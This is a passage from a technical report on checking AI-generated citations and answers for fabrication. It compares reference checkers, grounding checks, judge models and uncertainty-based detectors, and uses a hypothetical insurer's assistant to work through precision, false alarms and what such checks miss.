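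They tested a simple DOI lookup, twelve language models judging from memory, models with access to databases, and their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater. They also tested a "cascade", in which bibtex-updater decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a model that can search databases. The false-positive rates of the DOI lookup and the models working from memory ranged from 0.043 to 0.702. The last column of the table shows precision calculated for a collection in which 1% of references are bad.

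| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1% |
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 | 14% |
| Cascade with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 21% |

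For example, at 1% prevalence, 100 of 10,000 references are bad. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 91 of these and wrongly flag about 1,525 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 6% of its flags would be right. The cascade would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 366, so about 21% of its flags would be right.

Kim and colleagues assume a prevalence of 2% in their own analysis, which raises the precision of Opus 4.7 to 10.7%. They report that the best checkers find one bad reference in every 6 to 10 flags, while the worst find fewer than one in 35. That comparison omits the cascade, which would reach 35% precision by the same formula. They conclude that every flag needs human review and that a checker's usability depends largely on its false-positive rate.

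Database access raised GPT-5.1's recall from 0.837 to 0.967, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.411 to 0.478. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, which is the worst of the three rules for combining searches. Better rules produce far fewer false alarms from the same databases, so the problem is how the model used the searches.

Models that judge from memory are also less reliable on recent papers. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose to 0.759 on references that included real papers from 2024 and 2025, and several models rejected papers dated 2026 as future-dated. Results can also change over time. Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 0.072 in May 2026 to 0.154 in September with the same model name, prompt and settings. An insurer that chose this model based on the May figures would have had about twice as many false alarms to review by September.

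The cascade's results look excellent, but its authors describe them as an upper bound. They developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, and the program's checks partly match the benchmark's error types. The benchmark also includes a genuine reference only if at least two databases contain its title, which excludes the unindexed works that are hardest to check with a database search.

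The model in the cascade also contributed very little. Of the 1,119 references behind these figures, the rule-based program decided 882 and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. The model judged 151 of those to be bad, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided, and the scoring counted the undecided ones as flags. Flagging all 237 without consulting the model would have changed only two results. The figures are therefore mainly evidence for the rule-based stage, which is the part most likely to benefit from the shared design.

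Results outside machine learning are weaker. On biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, the rule-based program could not determine whether 71% of the genuine references existed. The cascade classified all of them but wrongly flagged 18.9% as fabricated. At that rate, if 1% of references were fabricated, only about 5% of those it flagged would be fabricated.

### Five tools on real documents

HALLMARK gives each checker a reference already divided into fields. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, instead tested five available tools on references from three scholarly documents. They used whole PDFs where a tool accepted them, so the results also include errors in extracting the references. They checked all 104 references by hand and found 71 real and 33 problematic.

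| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but wrongly flagged half of the real ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 28% of the real references and missed almost half of the problematic ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to poor extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases, limits on requests and sensitivity to formatting.

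The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other documents. The high false-positive rates are harder to dismiss because all five tools had them. They suggest that an insurer would see a higher rate of false alarms on its own documents than in the best HALLMARK results.

### Fabricated references in published papers

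In the largest audit so far, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

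Badalova and Mayr describe an audit of 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. The auditors compared each reference with the record behind its identifier and, where the two disagreed, searched for the cited title elsewhere. After automated filtering and manual validation, they counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. *The Lancet* later published an erratum to the letter.

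This count probably leaves out many fabrications, since a model can invent a reference without an identifier. According to Practical Neurology, the validation estimated the audit's precision but not its recall, and the audit could not determine whether the references came from AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers). The 4,046 cases are about 0.004% of the references checked. Another 2026 study, by Zhao and colleagues, estimated a rate of 0.27% for the same archive in 2025, dozens of times higher. Badalova and Mayr explain that this study measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before language models. That method includes references without identifiers, but it may also count real works missing from the databases. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

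Expert reviewers do not reliably notice fabricated citations. GPTZero, which makes AI detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari reports that it found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. Ansari classed 66 of the citations as completely invented and 27 as mixing real and false details.

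Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at AI and security conferences. Their checker flagged 2,530, which a team of 16 people reviewed over about a month. The team confirmed 739 as invalid, in 604 papers. That is 29% of the flagged citations and about 0.03% of all the citations checked. At that prevalence, the HALLMARK cascade would have a precision below 1%. Xu and colleagues' checker had higher precision because it has an easier task, which is to determine whether a work with nearly the same title exists anywhere, including on the open web. It does not flag wrong authors, venues or years, and the 739 exclude any invented citations that it passed.

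Fabricated references are far more common in text that comes straight from a model. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to supply citations from memory, the hallucinated share ranged from 14% to 95% across the models. If 20% of references are bad, the precision of Opus 4.7 rises to about 60% and that of the cascade to about 87%. A lookup is therefore most efficient right after the model writes a reference. If an insurer's assistant may cite only the documents it has fetched, the insurer should see fewer fabricated citations, and it can check every citation against its own list of documents.

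### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material, usually false citations. It listed 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The latest available count is 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill, which took the figures from the database.

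The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026. It mostly covers cases in which a court found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It does not include filings that nobody challenged, so the growth may partly reflect more vigilant judges and opponents.

In a recent Massachusetts insurance coverage dispute, a federal judge found that a lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" case citations and holdings in three filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

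Legal citations are in some ways easier to check than scholarly ones. The citation "171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026)" gives the volume, the series, the first page, the court and the year of *United States v. Farris*. A program can look up that page and compare the case name. Legal databases hold nearly all the published decisions of the US federal appeals courts, so a missing appeals decision is much stronger evidence that a citation was made up than a missing paper is. Their coverage of trial court orders and unpublished rulings is less complete.

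Lawyers also use citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, which trace how later courts have treated a case. A citator can warn that a later court has overruled a real case, which a check that the case exists would miss.

The names of invented cases now appear in legal databases, because judges mention them in orders penalising the people who cited them. A text search for an invented case may find one of these orders, so a checker has to look for the decision itself. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent these hallucinated cases.

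An existence check will also pass a real case with an invented quotation. In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, lawyers admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that their corrected version dropped the false quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Other fabrications involve no citation. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

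### Does a real work with wrong details count?

Researchers and conferences disagree about how to classify references that point to a real work but get its details wrong. The *Lancet* letter, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, counts a reference as fabricated only if its title matches no existing publication. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter rule. It scores the title, authors, identifier, venue and year separately, giving each a 1 if it is consistent with the record and a 0 if it isn't, then multiplies the five scores, so a reference with one wrong field counts as fake. It allows some leeway for variations in names and for preprints that later appeared in a journal.

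Conference rules on hallucinated references also vary. Kim and colleagues report that ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, told its area chairs not to count a wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors as a hallucination. ICLR 2026, also a machine learning conference, grouped nonexistent documents with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL 2026, a language technology conference, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them.

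The definition used changes which checker looks best. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types involve real works, such as a paper credited to the wrong conference or a preprint cited as if a conference had published it. These four types make up 27% of the bad references in the benchmark's public test set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checker configurations under three definitions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct and incorrect results for both good and bad references. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

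| Treatment of real works with wrong details | Cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as bad references | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave them out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count them as good, so that flagging one is an error | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade leads by a wide margin under the first definition but falls behind under the last, because it flags 99% of these references while bibtex-updater flags 60%. Of the 20 configurations, 16 change rank between the two definitions.

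The narrower definition is fairer when a flag may lead to an accusation. People also miscite real works, so a wrong year is poor evidence that a model invented anything, and a reader can usually still find the work. The stricter rule suits a copy editor who wants every detail right. An insurer can avoid choosing between them by recording "mismatch" and "not found" separately. Staff can quickly correct a wrong year, but a missing source may leave a refused claim without support.

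## How can a system check that a source supports the answer?

Checking that a source supports an answer requires comparing the content of the two, which engineers call a grounding check. Looking up the source only shows whether it exists. The comparison is easier to automate in an insurer's assistant because the system already has the passages it fetched.

### The steps of a grounding check

A checker usually begins by splitting the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. For example, "It covers your shed, and the excess is $500" becomes "The home policy covers the customer's shed" and "The excess on the home policy is $500". A language model normally does the splitting, and it can introduce errors, for instance by dropping a condition from the end of a sentence.

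Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that how a checker splits an answer into claims also changes the score. Suppose an answer tells a customer that the policy covers the roof, the walls and the fence, with an excess of $500, but the policy excludes fences. A checker that treats the list as a single claim finds one failure in two claims, an error rate of 50%. If it splits the list into three, it finds one failure in four, an error rate of 25%.

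The checker then matches each claim to passages that might support it. If there are only three short passages, it can use them all. It cuts a longer source, such as a 90-page policy, into blocks and picks the ones closest to the claim, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings are useful for finding the right passage but poor for judging whether it supports the claim, since "the excess is $250" and "the excess is $500" are about the same thing and get similar numbers. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a detector built on embeddings wrongly flagged 87.7% of 65 faithful answers.

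Next, the checker classifies each claim as supported by the passages, contradicted by them, or left open because they lack the information. Researchers call this task natural language inference and say that a passage "entails" a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

Finally, the checker combines the results for each statement. The strictest rule fails the whole answer if any statement fails, which makes sense for a letter refusing a claim but increases false alarms. If the checker wrongly fails 2% of good statements, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of good answers that contain ten statements. Reporting the share of statements that pass avoids this, but an answer with one dangerous error and nine harmless statements then scores 90%.

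### One answer with three claims

Suppose a customer writes, "I've been working overseas for three months and a storm has damaged my roof. Am I covered?" The search fetches this clause from the current policy:

"We pay for storm damage to the home unless it has been unoccupied for more than 60 days. You pay the first $500 of each claim."

The assistant replies, "Your excess is $500. Your policy pays for storm damage to your home. You can report the damage online at any time." The insurer does accept online reports at any hour, but that isn't in the clause.

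| Claim | Likely result from a checker | Judgement of a claims handler |
|---|---|---|
| The excess is $500 | Supported | Correct |
| The policy pays for storm damage to the home | Supported | Seriously misleading, because the home may have been empty for three months |
| The customer can report damage online at any time | Absent | Correct and helpful |

Under the strict rule, the checker flags this answer only because of the harmless sentence about online reports. If the insurer's software deletes that sentence, the answer passes and the customer still believes that the policy covers the roof.

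A strict checker would fail the claim about storm damage, because the clause supports it only under a condition. But most customers live in their homes, and for them the claim is fine without the condition. A checker that flagged every missing exception would reject a large share of the answers that staff consider good. To determine whether a missing exception matters, a checker needs the customer's question as well as the claim and the passage, but many checkers compare only the claim and the passage.

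People also disagree about the sentence on online reports. An insurer that wants its assistant to state only what its documents contain would call the sentence a fault, but the claims handler, who knows that it is true, would not.

### How RAGTruth was built

Developers of grounding checkers often train or test them on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 answers in which people marked the words that the source did not support. The answers came from six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B), which each completed the same 2,965 tasks. In 989 tasks, the model answered an everyday question from three retrieved passages. In 943 it summarised a news article, and in 1,033 it described a restaurant or nightlife business from a structured record and customer reviews.

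Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently read each answer. They marked each unsupported stretch as a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as evident or subtle. In one example, the source said that the best ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy, and the answer said between 20 and 32. When the two annotators differed considerably, the team arranged a third review.

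RAGTruth's annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were at fault. Some of a detector's apparent errors on RAGTruth are therefore cases where careful people disagree. The exact boundaries of an error are especially hard to define. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

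About 43% of the answers in RAGTruth contained at least one hallucination, with rates ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral 7B. The overall rate is far above the 2% in the insurer example, so a detector's precision will be much higher on RAGTruth than in deployment.

Niu and colleagues label a true statement as a hallucination if it is absent from the source, because models often get such details wrong. They tag these cases so that users of the data can treat them differently. They also count it as a hallucination when a model interprets an empty field as "no". An insurer should probably copy that rule, because a blank field for previous claims does not show that the customer has made none.

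A checker trained on RAGTruth learns these conventions, along with patterns in the output of six models from 2023. RAGTruth contains nothing like an insurance policy, with its definitions, exclusions and cross-references.

### Small classifiers and judge models

Deployers can choose between two main types of checker. One is a small model trained only for this task. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, makes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which reads a source and an answer and outputs a score between 0 and 1. On its public leaderboard, Vectara counts any answer that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's word-level labels. It classifies each token separately, so it can show a reviewer which words to check.

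The other type is a general-purpose judge model prompted to decide whether the source supports the answer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared both types on four collections of summaries labelled by people. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's recall and the share of good outputs it correctly passes, for which random guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for checkers that read each summary whole.

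| Checker | Parameters | Average of four collections | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 as judge | 70 billion | 74.4% | 81.6% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Undisclosed | 77.4% | 85.1% | 62.5% |

FaithBench is deliberately hard. It uses articles on which existing detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, disagreed, so it is especially hard for those detectors. But HHEM also did poorly on RAGTruth's summaries, although Vectara had used RAGTruth's training set to develop it. Several of the FaithBench researchers work at Vectara, which makes these poor results for the company's own product more credible.

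Splitting summaries into claims did not reliably improve scores. It raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%, but raised its average only from 65.8% to 67.1% and lowered MiniCheck's average from 73.5% to 71.2%. A deployer may still want to split answers so that staff can see which claim failed.

If 2% of the insurer's 100,000 monthly answers were ungrounded, and a judge with 77% balanced accuracy had 77% recall and a 23% false-positive rate, it would catch 1,540 of the 2,000 ungrounded answers and wrongly flag 22,540 grounded ones. Only about 6% of its flags would be correct. The insurer's answers may be easier to check than these summaries, but the false-positive rate would have to be much lower for staff to review every flag.

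GPT-4o is an old model now, and judges have improved. Niu and colleagues found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth clearly beat a prompted GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the bad answers, but only 46.9% of its flags were right, against 76.9% for the trained model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on four collections and found that a carefully prompted judge now often rivals methods that learn from labelled examples. On errors that models had made naturally, all five detectors still fell well short of what a deployer would want. Scores were much higher on HaluEval, a collection of artificial errors, so a vendor that quotes results on such errors will probably overstate its product's performance.

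The largest improvement came from giving a judge better examples. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which shows the judge other summaries of the same article with people's notes on the mistakes in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without such examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that people had marked as having unwanted hallucinations, and 27 of the 203 marked as consistent. An insurer could do the same for its most common questions by having staff annotate several past answers about each clause, though the method helps little with clauses that nobody has annotated.

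FaithJudge also assessed 84 summaries with statements like the one about online reports. People had marked these summaries as "benign", meaning that the added information was absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. FaithJudge flagged 34 of them and passed 50. An insurer that wants such statements consistently flagged, or consistently passed, cannot rely on the judge's default behaviour.

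The two types also differ in access, cost and delay. The insurer can download a small classifier and run it on its own computers, so customers' text never leaves the company. To use a rented judge, it must send the question, the passages and the answer to another firm. It can avoid this by running a judge with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.3, if it has the hardware.

An LLM judge is cheap compared with human reviewers. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates that one call to GPT-4.1, with 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, costs about $0.014, or roughly $1,400 a month for the insurer's 100,000 answers. *The Semantic Illusion* reports spending about $0.02 on 200 one-word verdicts from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which would be $10 a month. Checking each claim in a separate call would multiply either figure by the average number of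 claims per answer.

Delay is a more serious constraint. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026), judges built on the strongest models take several seconds, which is too slow to check an answer while the customer waits. The paper proposes a language model with 3 billion parameters that gives its verdict as a single token, a design that combines features of both types. *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes the verdict from a second model's internal state instead of its written reply.

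Many deployers will want a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one on some. *RAGScope* (2026) studies a low-cost score that can either send high-risk answers to review or automatically accept only low-risk ones. With this arrangement, the judge can't catch bad answers that the first check passes. If a classifier has 66% recall and a judge has 77%, and their errors are independent, the pair catches 0.66 × 0.77 ≈ 51% of the bad answers. With false-positive rates of 34% and 23%, it wrongly flags about 8% of the good ones. Compared with using the judge alone, the insurer would have far fewer flags to review but would miss about 980 bad answers a month instead of 460.

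### How often do cited sources fail to support an answer?

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model read the conversation and asked a follow-up question, so each conversation had three answers. The tested models were instructed to cite sources for their factual claims.

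A judge based on GPT-5-mini then checked samples of the answers. For non-programming questions, it took up to five claims from each answer, searched the web, opened the cited pages and PDFs, and extracted up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It checked separately whether the reference was right and whether the source supported the claim, and counted a failure on either as a hallucination. For programming questions, it checked whole answers for invented packages and functions.

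| Model | Average hallucination rate without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat mode) | 75.8% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.7 with reasoning | 77.1% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 80.1% | Not tested |

Fan and colleagues also tested smaller and older models from the same families, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models date from 2025 and have successors, and within the GPT and Claude families the more capable models made fewer errors, so current models may well do better. The test questions are also much harder than those an insurer's assistant would get. The researchers deliberately included little-known papers and specialist details, whereas the assistant answers from a small set of the insurer's own documents.

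The results on research papers count failed references separately from sources that do not support the claim. Web search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but the source still failed to support 29.5% of its claims. For GPT-5.2 with web search, the reference failed in 6.4% of claims and the source failed to support 51.6%. Both models mostly cited real papers, which would pass a lookup, but often attributed things to them that the papers did not contain. One example claim in the benchmark correctly cites the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but says that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper stresses that its answers should not change over time.

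One cause is that the models could not open PDFs from their search results. Many papers are available mainly in that format, so the models wrote about papers they had not fully read. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later in the conversation.

Search did not help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% without search to 35.6% with it, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

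The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an older method that reads only search-result snippets, so reading the full text is worthwhile. The 30% is approximate because the judge differed from the consensus on roughly one verdict in eight, and the check covered only one of the four subjects.

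A language model wrote 50 of the legal questions, based on past California bar exams. The other 200 came from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested commercial legal research tools. The researchers put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Some questions contained a false premise, to test whether the tool would correct it. People graded the answers and counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. The study tested 2024 versions, so the figures are a poor guide to the versions on sale now. But the results show that a tool can search a professional database of real cases and still misreport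 them, often in ways that only a reader of the case would notice.

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which they describe in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. It splits answers to medical questions into statements and uses a language model to compare each one with the cited sources. They ran it on seven models with 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors check the automated judgements. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this evidence is also dated.

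The rates in these three studies look similar but measure different things. *Hallucination-Free?* counts answers, SourceCheckup reports both answers and statements, and the HalluHard average combines claims in three subjects with whole answers in programming.

### What a grounding check misses

A grounding check doesn't test whether the source is the right one, so even a perfect check passes the $250 excess copied from last year's policy. The insurer can prevent this with a much simpler test that compares the document's dates with the date of the customer's policy.

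The check also misses omissions, because it only looks for support for the statements the assistant made. "Your excess is $500" would get a perfect score as a reply to the customer overseas, although it doesn't mention the empty home. For each of its most common questions, the insurer could list the points every answer must include and have a judge model look for them, but somebody has to write and update those lists.

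Long documents create a different problem, because the evidence for an answer may be spread across several pages. Suppose a customer asks whether a policy covers damage from a 50 mph wind. Page 12 says the policy covers storm damage, and page 3 defines a storm as winds of at least 55 mph. The assistant correctly answers no. A checker that picks the passage closest to the claim will probably choose page 12 and mark the correct answer as contradicted. To get this right, it has to find both passages, combine them and compare the two wind speeds. Sending the whole policy to a judge model avoids having to select passages, but it costs more and the judge still has to find the definition.

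The check also can't show whether the assistant used the source. A system can write an answer from what its model learned in training and then search for a passage to cite, much as Deloitte's team finished its analysis before AI tools completed the citations. If the passage happens to agree, the answer is grounded and the citation is useful to the reader. But when the insurer raises its excess from $500 to $600, an assistant that relies on its training may still say $500, while one that reads the policy will change its answer. Staff can test for this by changing the figure in a copy of the passage and asking the same question again.

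### Why a leaderboard inherits its detector's errors

Vectara's leaderboard ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising more than 7,700 articles. The commercial version of HHEM scores every summary, and the share it flags becomes the model's hallucination rate. That share mixes real hallucinations with the detector's mistakes:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

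The detector's mistakes may depend on how a model writes, and this can put models in the wrong order on a leaderboard. If its error rates were the same for every model, the ranking would still be correct even though the measured rates were wrong. Suppose the detector has 80% recall. One model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries but rephrases so freely that the detector wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, so its measured rate is 1.6% + 9.8% = 11.4%. Another hallucinates in 6% but stays close to the original wording, so the detector wrongly flags only 3% of its good summaries. Its measured rate is 4.8% + 2.8% = 7.6%, so the leaderboard ranks it above the first model even though it hallucinates more often.

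In late 2025 Vectara reported hallucination rates of 3.3% for the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 13.6% for the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, and more than 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models may add more of their own inferences when they summarise, or their summaries may be harder for HHEM to match to the source. We cannot separate these two explanations using the leaderboard figures. Vectara's finding that longer articles produce more hallucinations is ambiguous in the same way, because longer articles are also harder for a detector to check.

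A better detector reduces the problem but does not remove it. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap is too small to interpret given FaithJudge's known errors. On FaithBench, FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of consistent summaries. At that false-positive rate, even a model that never hallucinated would score 13%, so FaithJudge must raise fewer false alarms on the leaderboard's material than on FaithBench. Evaluators therefore cannot use its error rates from one test to correct its results on another. They would need people to label a sample of each model's own summaries.

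## Can a fabricated answer be detected without a source to check against?

Some of an assistant's statements have no source to check against. Suppose the insurer's assistant drafts a recommendation to refuse a roof claim because concrete tiles last 30 years and the customer's are 35 years old. If none of the insurer's documents gives the lifetime of a roof tile, a grounding check can show only that the 30-year figure is unsupported. To estimate whether the model invented the figure, a detector has to look for signs that the model was uncertain when it wrote it.

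Engineers use three kinds of signal, and each needs a different level of access to the model.

| Signal | What the deployer needs | Extra answers to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each token it wrote | None |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Only the text | Usually 5 to 10 |
| Probe of internal activations | The numbers the model computes internally, and labelled examples | None |

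An insurer that rents a hosted model always gets the text, sometimes gets token probabilities and almost never gets internal activations. None of these signals measures whether a statement is true. A model can be more confident in a false answer than in a correct one.

### Token probabilities

Perplexity summarises the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens of its answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

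Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.216, their geometric mean is 0.6, and the perplexity is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. A model certain of every token would score 1, and a higher score means less certainty.

A low probability may only mean that the model had several ways to say the same thing. "Concrete tiles last about 30 years" and "You can expect 30 years from concrete tiles" split the probability between them, although both give the same figure. A related method avoids this problem by asking the model whether its own answer is true and using the probability of the reply "False" as the score.

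If the provider doesn't release token probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running the answer through a separate open-weight model and using that model's probabilities. These measure how unlikely the answer is under the second model. Belikova and Rykov point out that uncertainty scores generally need the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

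### Agreement between repeated answers

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short history of detectors that compare a model's repeated answers to the same question. Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It generates several more answers to a question and checks whether they support or contradict each sentence of the first. A model should keep repeating a fact it has learned, while details it invents should vary between answers.

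In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues published a version of semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The detector first asks the question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to differ. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "about 30 years" and "three decades" go together. *HalluScan* (2026) estimates the share of each group, pₖ, by counting answers, and computes the entropy as

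H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers the question about roof tiles ten times.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 30 years | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 100 years | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. This version needs only the text of the answers, while others also weight each answer by its probability.

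If the assistant answers "30 years" all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A false answer that the model always repeats therefore has the same entropy as a fact it has learned well. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The paper's remedy is to retrain the model so that its answers vary more when it is uncertain, but an insurer that rents its model usually can't do this.

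Fetched documents make the problem worse. If the search returns last year's policy, every prompt will include it, and all ten answers will probably give the old excess of $250.

The method can also raise false alarms on questions with many right answers. If asked to name one thing that can damage a roof, the assistant might say hail, wind or a falling branch, and the entropy would be high even though every answer is correct. Long answers, such as page-long recommendations, rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the detector has to split them into claims and test each claim separately.

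### Probes

Before it chooses a token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Engineers fit w and b to answers that a person or another model has labelled right or wrong.

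Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To label the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such item in thousands of answers and mark whether it was supported. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real items, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones and semantic entropy caught 39%.

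These rates apply to single items, and false alarms add up over an answer, as they do in a grounding check. If its errors are independent, the probe will flag about 65% of good answers that mention ten names and dates. The probe is designed to detect items that don't exist, so it may miss an answer that credits a real engineer with a real standard written by somebody else.

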